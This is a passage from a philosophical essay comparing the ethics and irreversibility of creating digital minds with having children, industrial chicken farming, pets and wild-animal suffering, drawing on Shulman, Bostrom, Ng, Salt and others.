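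Existing interests provide the clearest reason to treat the two cases differently, but that reason concerns what the law should forbid rather than which acts are wrong. Someone could think that having a baby and creating a digital child are equally wrong and still support banning only the second.

Artificial wombs would remove much of the difference between enforcing a ban on births and enforcing a ban on digital minds. If all babies grew in clinics from donated cells, a government could stop births by closing the clinics, without interfering with anyone's body. Most people would surely still be appalled. They would object partly because the ban kept people from becoming parents, and a couple who wanted a digital child could make the same objection.

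## Population growth that cannot be undone

A country can repeal a ban on digital minds, but if it permits them and later regrets it, it may be unable to go back, because by then it could contain a great many beings with interests of their own. An opponent of digital minds can use this against the parity objection, because human populations grow slowly enough for people to adjust.

### Why digital minds would be hard to take back

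A digital mind that wants to go on living would have a claim not to be deleted, even if its makers regret creating it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that this claim could be especially strong. Software firms constantly replace old versions with new ones. If they did the same with digital minds, they would delete minds that were mentally mature, only weeks old and able to live for a very long time. People usually think it worse to die at 20 than at 80, and these minds would lose far more of their possible lives than a 20-year-old does.

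The makers of a digital mind could pause it instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to revive them later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the budget on this. Nobody can pause a child, so in this respect creating a digital mind is easier to undo than having a child. But a paused mind may have a claim to be revived, in which case its makers would owe revival to every copy they had paused.

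Digital minds might also have claims to money and votes. Suppose a country of 50 million people pays each of them a basic income of $12,000 a year, which costs $600 billion. If 450 million digital minds join them with an equal claim, everyone gets $1,200 from the same budget, which is too little to feed a person, though it might keep a program running. Shulman and Bostrom point out that distributing the money according to how much good it does could be even worse for humans, since the sum that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind going for a year. The digital minds would also have 90% of the votes, so humans could not outvote them to reverse the policy that had let them in.

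Humans can avoid all these claims by never creating the minds. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues on similar grounds against creating beings with stronger claims than ours. Someone who thinks we have duties only to those who exist can refuse to create digital minds, but once they exist, her principle requires her to consider their interests.

The makers could also lose control of the software. Anyone with the file and enough hardware could run the mind, and it might be impossible to find every copy. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor privately owned computers that could run digital minds. A digital mind could do the inspecting, report any crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. This might protect people's privacy, but a government could hardly enforce a complete ban on digital minds this way, because the inspectors would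 be digital minds too.

### One mind that doubles every month

Suppose one digital mind copies itself once a month, and so does every copy. There are 2 minds after one month, 4 after two and 4,096 after a year. After 33 months there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. The last doubling, from 4.3 billion to 8.6 billion, takes one month. The human population took about 48 years to double from 4 billion in 1974 to 8 billion in 2022.

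Speed makes growth harder to reverse because people need time to notice a mistake and agree on what to do. If a legislature took two years to pass a law against copying, one mind would become 16.8 million in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this problem by imagining history at ten times its actual speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier course.

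Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could multiply exponentially or even faster until something else limited them. They expect owners to be able to add hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. So whether the population could double every month depends first on how much hardware a mind needs.

### What chips and electricity allow

An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 700 watts. That speed matches a common estimate for the human brain, so suppose each digital mind needs one such chip. The world probably has the equivalent of a few tens of millions of them in October 2026. Even if every one ran a digital mind, the monthly doubling would use them all up after about 25 months.

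It would also run out of electricity. At 700 watts each, 8.6 billion minds would need about 6 terawatts, while the world generates about 3.5 terawatts on average. If newer chips halved the power needed, the minds would still use most of the world's supply. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, these minds would take up about a quarter of all AI computing capacity.

If a digital mind needs only as much computing as a small language model, which Shiller puts at 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, 12 million H100s could in theory run 8.6 billion minds. The chips would draw about 8.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Real chips rarely reach their rated speed, so running that many minds would take several times more chips and power, but the world could probably supply both within a few years.

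Nobody knows which figure is closer to what sentience requires. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics does not rule out minds that use far less power than today's chips.

Shiller still expects demand to be the tighter limit, partly because the chip industry has kept up with it for half a century. But he is counting products that people want to use. If digital minds could earn money and buy hardware, they might make copies for their own reasons, even without human customers.

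### Human numbers will probably peak

The latest United Nations projection dates from 2024, because the UN has postponed the next one until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the UN expects the human population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and fall to around 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. Some other demographers expect an earlier, lower peak.

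The main reason is that people are having fewer children. Women now have 2.3 on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

Human population growth is also slow to stop. According to [Re]Group, the projection has fertility falling below replacement level in 2036, about half a century before the population peaks. In the meantime, a very large generation of young women will be having children, which keeps the number of births high even as families shrink.

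Still, human population growth seems likely to end without anyone forbidding it, because most parents want only a few children. Pregnancy and childcare take so much time and effort that few people would have twenty. A digital mind could copy itself almost immediately, and the copy could start work at once, so there may be no comparable reason for it to stop at a few copies.

### Limits on copying

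Shulman and Bostrom therefore propose legal limits. They imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would then restrict reproduction, since a few people could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. If we would accept such restrictions on ourselves, it may be fair to impose them on digital minds that can multiply as easily.

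One restriction would require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond that covers its needs. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, a bond for 80 years would be about $700,000, so few owners could afford to make a million copies. A government could also issue a fixed number of permits. To stop anyone from winning an election by making copies, the law could require the original and its copies to share one vote.

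Making copies share a vote would remove the incentive, but it seems unfair to the copies. If a mind makes seven copies, each of the eight has an eighth of a vote, though seven of them had no say in being created. We would not give a girl less of a vote because she has seven siblings. Bostrom and Shulman defend a similar measure for minds illegally copied in large numbers, because it would discourage the crime. That may be necessary, but it puts part of the burden on the victims.

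These limits must also be in place before the copying starts, because a government that waited until digital minds had most of the votes would need their agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most digital minds to support the arrangement. This would make it more stable, though it would mean choosing their political loyalties for them.

### Four choices compared

Creating digital minds is therefore much harder to reverse than waiting. With human reproduction, by contrast, ending births is the choice that eventually becomes irreversible.

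| Choice | What people could still do later | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Create digital minds | Stop making more, and pause some | The claims of existing minds, and perhaps the spread of their software |
| Postpone digital minds | Create them | The loss of whatever good they would have done in the meantime |
| Have children | Have fewer, or none | The claims of the children already born |
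| End all births | Resume births for about 45 years | Extinction, after that |

The figure is 45 years because a girl born on the last day before births stopped could have children until her mid-forties. Frozen embryos and donated eggs might extend this somewhat. A ban on births until 2050, like the one Metzinger proposes for conscious machines, would therefore still be reversible when it ended, though it would do harm in the meantime.

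Ending births for good would also rule out creating digital minds, since nobody would be left to build them. Postponing digital minds does not rule out anything comparable, because people can still create them in 2050 or 2150 as long as they survive and keep the necessary knowledge.

This difference is real, but it matters only to people who are unsure. An antinatalist who is certain that every birth is wrong would want the end of births to be permanent. Reversibility matters to the rest of us because we might later find out that we were wrong.

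### A temporary ban or a permanent one?

Suppose digital minds are equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 to the world. Creating them now and banning them forever both have an expected value of 0. If people could wait, find out which it was and create the minds only if they would be good, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 = +50. If the delay reduced the benefit by a tenth, this would fall to +45. If people had only a one-in-five chance of finding out before the ban ended, and extended it whenever they had not found out, waiting would still be worth 0.2 × 45 = +9.

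The argument from irreversibility supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one. A permanent ban would have no advantage over a temporary one that people extended when necessary, and it would give up the benefits of digital minds if they turned out to be good.

A supporter of a permanent ban can reply that governments might let a temporary ban lapse because firms lobbied against it, not because anyone had learned anything. This fear is reasonable, but the law could reduce the risk by keeping the ban in force until the legislature voted to lift it. A permanent ban has a similar weakness, since a later legislature can repeal it.

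A ban that nobody could repeal would itself be an irreversible choice. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI might make such a ban possible, because countries could build machines to enforce a treaty indefinitely. They advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

The consent objection would support a permanent ban on creating digital sentience, because waiting would not resolve it, but the objection applies equally to having children. Objections based on our ignorance or on bad laws count much less against having children, but they support only a temporary ban. Conklin argues that we are obliged not to create AI systems whose interests exceed ours, because they would endanger both humanity and themselves. That obligation would presumably end if someone found a way to make them safe.

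### What delay would cost

Supporters of digital minds think we would lose a lot by waiting to create them. Shulman and Bostrom note that, according to many views on which creating good new lives is valuable, never creating such minds would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of the future's value. They also think humans and digital minds could both do very well. In their view, humans might be far richer than they are today with only 0.01% of all resources, because digital minds, with the other 99.99%, would create so much wealth.

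This is mostly an argument against a permanent ban. A delay of 24 years takes away only 0.0024% of a million-year future. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Delay matters more to people alive now, some of whom hope to live on as brain emulations. Bostrom and Shulman think this would be possible. If they are right, and if emulation would otherwise be available soon, even a short delay could deprive many people of that chance, because about 60 million people die each year. Both assumptions are doubtful, though, and a ban could make an exception for emulations of dying volunteers who agreed not to be copied.

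The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* were divided over a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, though they leaned slightly in favor. Some wanted time to prepare, while others worried that a ban would delay the development of safeguards or that the first digital minds would appear later, when more was at stake. The growth of computing power gives some support to this last worry. If each mind needed as much computing as a human brain, today's chips could run tens of millions at most, but in Shiller's moderate scenario the chips of 2050 could run about 32 billion. If a ban ended in 2050 without limits on copying, the first mind could be copied many more times than it could today before the hardware ran out.

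A ban on creating digital minds in one country might also move the work elsewhere, and it would do little to preserve the choice for humanity if a less careful country created them anyway. Bostrom and Shulman warn the most ethically concerned developers and countries against restricting themselves so heavily that they fall behind, and would prefer several countries to act together. In 2023, they thought it premature to call for government regulation at all.

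### A birth can also start a line without end

So far the comparison has been between digital minds that multiply and humans who have a few children each. Creating one digital mind and having one child differ less. A child will also have a claim not to be killed, a vote and a need for support. She may have children of her own, and it would be wrong for her parents to stop her.

Her line may also grow forever. At today's average of 2.3 children per woman, and ignoring early deaths, each person adds half of that, or 1.15 people, to the next generation. Her line would then double about every five generations, since 1.15⁵ is about 2. At that rate, 33 doublings would take 165 generations, or about 4,600 years at 28 years each. This is much slower than 33 months, and the UN does not expect fertility to stay so high, but nothing about her birth limits how large her line can grow.

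The makers of a digital mind could prevent it from starting any population growth by giving it no ability to copy itself and keeping its only file secure. Someone who objects to creating digital minds only because this might start population growth that nobody can stop should therefore object less to this mind than to an ordinary baby, who could grow up to have children.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related point about Shulman and Bostrom. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a single being that is unusually good at turning resources into well-being, but their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans. A large population can have a strong combined claim even if no member has a stronger claim than a human does, so this argument doesn't apply to a single mind that nobody copies.

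However, its makers could still start something irreversible. Even if they kept the file secure, other people could learn from their methods and build digital minds that did copy themselves. One more birth does not have this effect, because people already know how to have children. The risk of spreading these methods is a strong reason to be careful about creating the first digital mind, but it would hardly apply to the thousandth.

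## Farmed, kept and wild animals

A firm that makes digital workers would choose their design, produce them in huge numbers and sell them. Parents do none of this, so an opponent of digital minds can cite these differences to explain why she accepts births. But people already create some sentient beings this way, including broiler chickens. If she objects to digital workers because of how the firm makes and sells them, she also has to object to producing and selling broiler chickens.

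### The broiler chicken

People kill roughly 75 billion chickens a year, most of them broilers, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about 205 million a day, more than the number of human babies born in a year.

Breeders have selected broiler chickens for fast growth since the middle of the last century. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, measured the effect by raising birds of all three types on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kg on average, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg.

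Many modern broilers have trouble carrying this weight. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, scored the walking of about 51,000 birds in British flocks at around 40 days old. More than 27% walked badly, and 3.3% could hardly walk at all. Danbury and colleagues (2000) found evidence that lameness hurts. They let birds choose between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did, and the lamer they were, the more of it they chose.

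If the birds that farmers keep for breeding could eat as much as they wanted, many would become too heavy to breed and would die early. Farmers therefore feed the birds much less, leaving them hungry for much of their lives.

Breeders now know about these problems and could sell slower-growing birds. They are like the firm that could have prevented its digital child's night terrors and didn't bother. Two companies supply most of the world's breeding stock, so a fault in one line can affect billions of birds, much as a flaw in a digital mind affects every copy.

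A chicken cannot form an informed opinion about having been created, so nobody can expect it to endorse its life in Lang's sense. The painkiller experiment shows only what a bird wants at the time. The evidence suggests that a lame broiler probably wouldn't approve of having been created even if it could understand the question. Farmers have a weaker excuse than the makers of the first digital worker would, because they know from billions of earlier birds how these lives go.

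An opponent who rejects the digital worker because of its design, its numbers or its sale must therefore also reject industrial chicken farming, unless she can find some other difference. She could plausibly say that a chicken matters less than a digital worker with a human-like mind, but this adds a premise about intelligence that her original argument did not contain. With that premise, she would have no objection to a firm that sold billions of simulated chickens, each as lame as the real ones. The need to eat excuses little of the industry, because most shoppers in rich countries could eat something else.

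None of this commits her to condemning parents, who do not breed their children for sale. The moral comparison is between creating digital workers and farming animals. It doesn't cover all chicken-keeping, since a family that keeps four healthy hens in a large garden is more like someone who raises one digital child with care.

### Does the pig gain from the demand for bacon?

An old defence of farming resembles OpenMind's claim that Emma owes her life to the company's plans for her. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." He added that there would be no pigs at all if everyone were Jewish.

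Henry Salt, who campaigned for vegetarianism, quoted this remark and replied to it in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). He mocks Stephen by imagining him passing a butcher's shop, pleased to have benefited the dead pig by eating its predecessor. Eating one pig may cause a farmer to breed another, but the pig that benefits is not the one eaten. A pig that is already alive would be better off if people stopped eating bacon, as long as somebody still fed it.

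Salt also has the pig point out that it did not "purchase life on condition of [its] own butchery". Nobody can make a bargain with an animal before it exists, so the farmer cannot claim that the pig owes him its flesh. For the same reason, a digital worker does not owe its maker labour, and a child does not owe its parents farm work.

Salt's other objection is more doubtful. In *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, he says it is absurd to compare existence with non-existence on behalf of animals not yet born, because there is no such thing as a non-existent animal. He makes a similar point in *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, citing the Roman poet Lucretius against the idea that existing is a benefit.

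If nobody can compare existing with never existing, Stephen cannot say that the pig gained by being born. But then nobody could say that a broiler chicken in constant pain would have been better off never hatching, or object on a digital mind's behalf to creating it for a life of misery. Benatar's argument against having children would fail for the same reason. The philosopher Peter Singer agreed with Salt in 1975, but changed his mind after reading Derek Parfit's work on the non-identity problem.

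Salt doesn't need such a strong claim. He also says our duties to animals begin at their birth, which is compatible with some lives being worth starting and others not. On this view, a farmer can wrong a pig by treating it badly even if its life is worth living.

Stephen's defence fails on its own terms if the animal's life is bad. According to the EA Forum's entry on "the logic of the larder" (Salt's name for this kind of argument), many animals in factory farms probably have lives with more suffering than happiness. If so, more demand for their meat means more bad lives. The defence is better suited to a pig that lives in a wood and roots all day, or to a digital clerk who is paid, enjoys the work and can resign. It may give some reason to create them, but it doesn't show that anyone may kill the pig or delete the clerk.

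The philosopher Nick Zangwill has revived the defence. He denies that it would also justify raising humans to eat, partly because humans could survive without their captors, whereas domesticated animals could not. Kreutz, in *No, We Don't Owe It To The Animals to Eat Them*, replies that we look after people who are too old or disabled to survive alone, and asks why we shouldn't do the same for animals. Kreutz seems right. Digital workers would be even more dependent than pigs, since they would stop running as soon as somebody stopped paying for the computer, and on Kreutz's view that dependence is a reason to support them rather than exploit them.

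### Pets

People breed and sell pets too, but mostly for company, and many owners love them. A well-kept mongrel probably has a good life even if its owner paid for it. So selling a sentient being doesn't guarantee that its life will be bad, though it can encourage breeders to ignore the animal's interests. Pugs, for example, have flat faces because buyers like the look, and many struggle to breathe as a result.

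A buyer who loses interest in a dog can take it to a shelter, and American shelters still kill hundreds of thousands of unwanted dogs and cats a year. The owner of a digital companion could get rid of it more easily, by cancelling a subscription. Parents can also give up a child, but no one may kill a child who can't be found a home.

### Most wild animals die young

Nobody designs wild animals or breeds them for sale. If digital minds are objectionable only because they would be designed, copied or sold, wild animals raise no similar objection. But if digital minds are objectionable because they would suffer, it matters how much suffering there is in nature. Metzinger thinks there is an enormous amount, since he regards evolution as the first explosion of suffering.

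The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of animal well-being in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). He asked which animals can have good or bad lives, whether their lives are good or bad on balance, and how people could improve them.

Ng answers the question about balance by starting from the number of offspring animals have. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and a common scallop about two million. If the number of bullfrogs stays roughly constant, only about two of each pair's offspring survive to replace them. The rest starve or are eaten by predators, usually before they are old enough to mate. Ng thinks such a life is probably bad on balance.

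In his invented example, each adult has ten offspring. Three survive and have lives worth +2 each, while the other seven have lives worth −1 each, so the total is 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had five offspring and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. Natural selection can favour the larger brood because it leaves more survivors, even though it produces more misery.

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, argues that most animals die shortly after they come into existence, that their suffering vastly outweighs their happiness, and that we should therefore try to intervene in nature. Animal Ethics' *Why wild animal suffering matters* adds that animals that die so early have little time to enjoy anything.

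That is true, but animals that die young also have little time to suffer. Suppose that a pair of frogs has 10,000 offspring, that two survive, and that each of the others suffers for one minute before it dies. That is about 5,000 minutes, or three and a half days, of suffering for each survivor. A frog that lives for several years could easily have that much enjoyment. But if a minute of being eaten alive is a hundred times as bad as a minute of basking in the sun is good, each survivor would need almost a year of enjoyment to make up for it. To tell whether the suffering outweighs the enjoyment, we need to know how long and how intensely the animals suffer, as well as how many die.

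Many of the 10,000 also die as eggs, before they can feel anything. Ng argues that only animals that can choose flexibly between responses are conscious, and he considers it debatable whether the simpler vertebrates and invertebrates can. An animal that fails to reproduce has not necessarily had a bad life. Michelle Graham, a researcher at the non-profit Wild Animal Initiative, gives the example of ants, most of which never reproduce because only the queens do.

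### An error in the mathematics

Ng also offered a mathematical argument for what he called the "Buddhist Premise", that suffering exceeds enjoyment. He assumed that enjoyment rewards animals for success, suffering penalizes them for failure, and both take energy to produce. He also assumed that each extra unit of energy produces less extra feeling than the one before.

Suppose that n animals fail for each one that succeeds. Let E be the successful animal's enjoyment and S each failure's suffering, with C_E and C_S as the costs of producing them. Natural selection then favours the largest value of E + S for which C_E + n × C_S stays within a fixed budget. At that point

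n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of cost would produce. When n is more than 1, C_S is smaller than C_E, so each failure suffers less than the successful animal enjoys. The reason is that suffering becomes more expensive for the species when more of its members fail. Ng thought that there would still be more suffering in total, because there are so many more failures.

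Twenty-four years later, he and the economist Zach Groff corrected this in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). They found that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee more suffering than enjoyment. The table below shows the result for three simple rules, with two failures for each success and S set at 1.

| Feeling produced by a cost of C | Successful animal's enjoyment | Total suffering of two failures |
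|---|---|---|
| C^(1/3) | 1.4 | 2 |
| C^(1/2) | 2 | 2 |
| C^(3/4) | 8 | 2 |

All three rules have diminishing returns, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only under the first. Groff and Ng show that suffering must exceed enjoyment if even the square of the feeling has diminishing returns. They also show that the balance could go either way under a logarithmic rule, which fits some findings about human perception. Nobody knows whether the square of the feeling has diminishing returns in any real animal.

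This correction does not show that wild animals have good lives. In a talk about the paper, Groff said that it does not affect the argument from early deaths, though he described that argument as a quick intuitive claim. He thinks people should pause before taking radical action on the assumption that suffering predominates.

### Restoring a marsh

Suppose a charity floods a drained field to bring back a marsh. Within a few years, hundreds of frogs live there, and thousands of tadpoles die every spring. Now suppose a firm plans to simulate a marsh with digital frogs that are just as sentient and die just as often. Someone who opposes the simulation because of the suffering in it has to explain why she doesn't also oppose restoring the real marsh.

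Metzinger's rule against risking an increase in total suffering applies to both if frogs can suffer. Groff and Ng's correction doesn't help the charity here, because it concerns whether enjoyment exceeds suffering, and only suffering matters under the rule. If the opponent also counts enjoyment, she can no longer be sure whether the marsh makes things worse, but Metzinger also objects to large risks that nobody can calculate.

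Some people accept this conclusion about conservation. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering recommends opposing habitat conservation as a realistic way to prevent suffering. By the essay's estimate, a typical person, by taking up land and resources, prevents about 14 million insect-years of suffering each year, with about ten insect deaths per insect-year. The birth of an American who lives 79 years would therefore prevent about 11 billion insects (14 million × 10 × 79) from living and dying.

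If that is right, and insects can suffer, having a child may reduce total suffering. A suffering-focused opponent of digital minds could then approve of births without appealing to the child's own happiness. But the author admits that the estimate is extremely uncertain, and also worries that humans will eventually spread suffering to other planets. Reducing insect suffering is also a strange reason to have a child, and the same reasoning would support creating a miserable digital worker to drain marshes if this prevented more suffering than the worker endured.

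Most people who want to protect marshes but not create digital minds will look for other replies. One is that species and ecosystems have value apart from the welfare of the animals in them. This could be the very good reason that Metzinger's rule requires, though he does not say so. It also favours existing species over new kinds of mind, as Frick's argument favours preserving humanity. But anyone who thinks that only suffering matters can't use this reply, and it is less clear how it applies when people try to bring back a species. In 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had produced three wolf pups with genes edited to resemble those of the extinct dire wolf. If the value of a lost species justifies creating these pups, opponents of digital minds need to explain why the value of an entirely new kind of mind could not justify creating one.

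A better reply is that creating a being that will suffer is different from failing to prevent one from being born. A firm that builds a digital frog is responsible for it in a way that someone walking past a pond is not responsible for the tadpoles there. Metzinger's rule reflects this difference to some extent, because it forbids increasing suffering but does not require us to eliminate existing suffering. An opponent of digital minds can therefore leave wild animals alone without being inconsistent.

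However, the charity that floods the field does more than leave nature alone. It doesn't make the frogs itself, but it knows that they will come and breed. Releasing animals to start a new population is even closer to creating their offspring. The distinction between creating lives and not preventing them is therefore a stronger defense of leaving nature alone than of restoring it. It is no defense of parents, who create their children just as the firm creates its digital frogs.

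The remaining reply is that we don't know enough to interfere. If people removed the herons from a marsh, more frogs might survive the summer and then starve. Ng accepts this reply for now. He thinks we should do nothing drastic until science has advanced a great deal, but should not rule out helping later. We already understand some interventions fairly well, such as leaving out bait that vaccinates wild foxes against rabies, and Horta thinks further research could greatly increase what we can do.

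Ignorance is a reason not to remove the herons, but restoring a marsh is an intervention too. Groff and Ng suggest basing environmental decisions on the better-known costs and benefits to humans until we know more about the animals. The charity could then flood the field if the marsh protected a nearby town from floods. But if enough benefit to humans can justify restoring the marsh despite our ignorance about suffering, it might also justify creating a digital mind, unless there is a further reason to be stricter about digital minds.

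### Antinatalism for all sentient life

Sentiocentric antinatalism is the view that no sentient being should come into existence, and that humans should prevent births in other species when they can. Its supporters reject the distinction between creating suffering and failing to prevent it. They think pleasure cannot make up for even slight new pain, and that it is speciesist (unfairly biased towards one species) to care about this only when the pain is human.

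Joona Räsänen argues in *Should Vegans Have Children?* (2023) that ethical vegans should also be antinatalists, because both views hold that suffering is bad and that we should avoid it. Louis Austin-Eames replies that the utilitarian arguments for the two views differ in important ways, so vegans may have children. Both discuss only domesticated animals. It is odd for a sentiocentric antinatalist to leave out wild animals, because a wild rabbit's pain is no less bad than a farmed rabbit's. Magnus Vinding had already advocated what he calls "wildlife antinatalism" in a 2016 essay.

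Applied consistently, sentiocentric antinatalism leads to a paradox, because preventing all other births would require some antinatalists to keep having children forever. Wild animals can't decide to stop breeding, so humans would have to sterilize them. If humans died out before they finished, the remaining animals would go on suffering for millions of years. A small group of antinatalists should therefore have children to continue the work. Once they had sterilized the last sentient animal, they would have to destroy plants and microbes too, in case these evolved into something sentient. Their descendants would then have to keep watch over the lifeless planet, because life might begin again.

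This is not a logical contradiction, since life might never begin again if they stopped. But following the principle would require them to keep doing what it condemns. An antinatalist can avoid the paradox by holding only that we should not create sentient beings ourselves. Someone who opposes births because a child cannot consent, for instance, has no obvious duty to sterilize wild animals such as frogs.

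Machines could also do much of the watching, though people might still have to repair them. If machines that felt nothing could do the repairs too, nobody would need to have children for this purpose, and the paradox would disappear.
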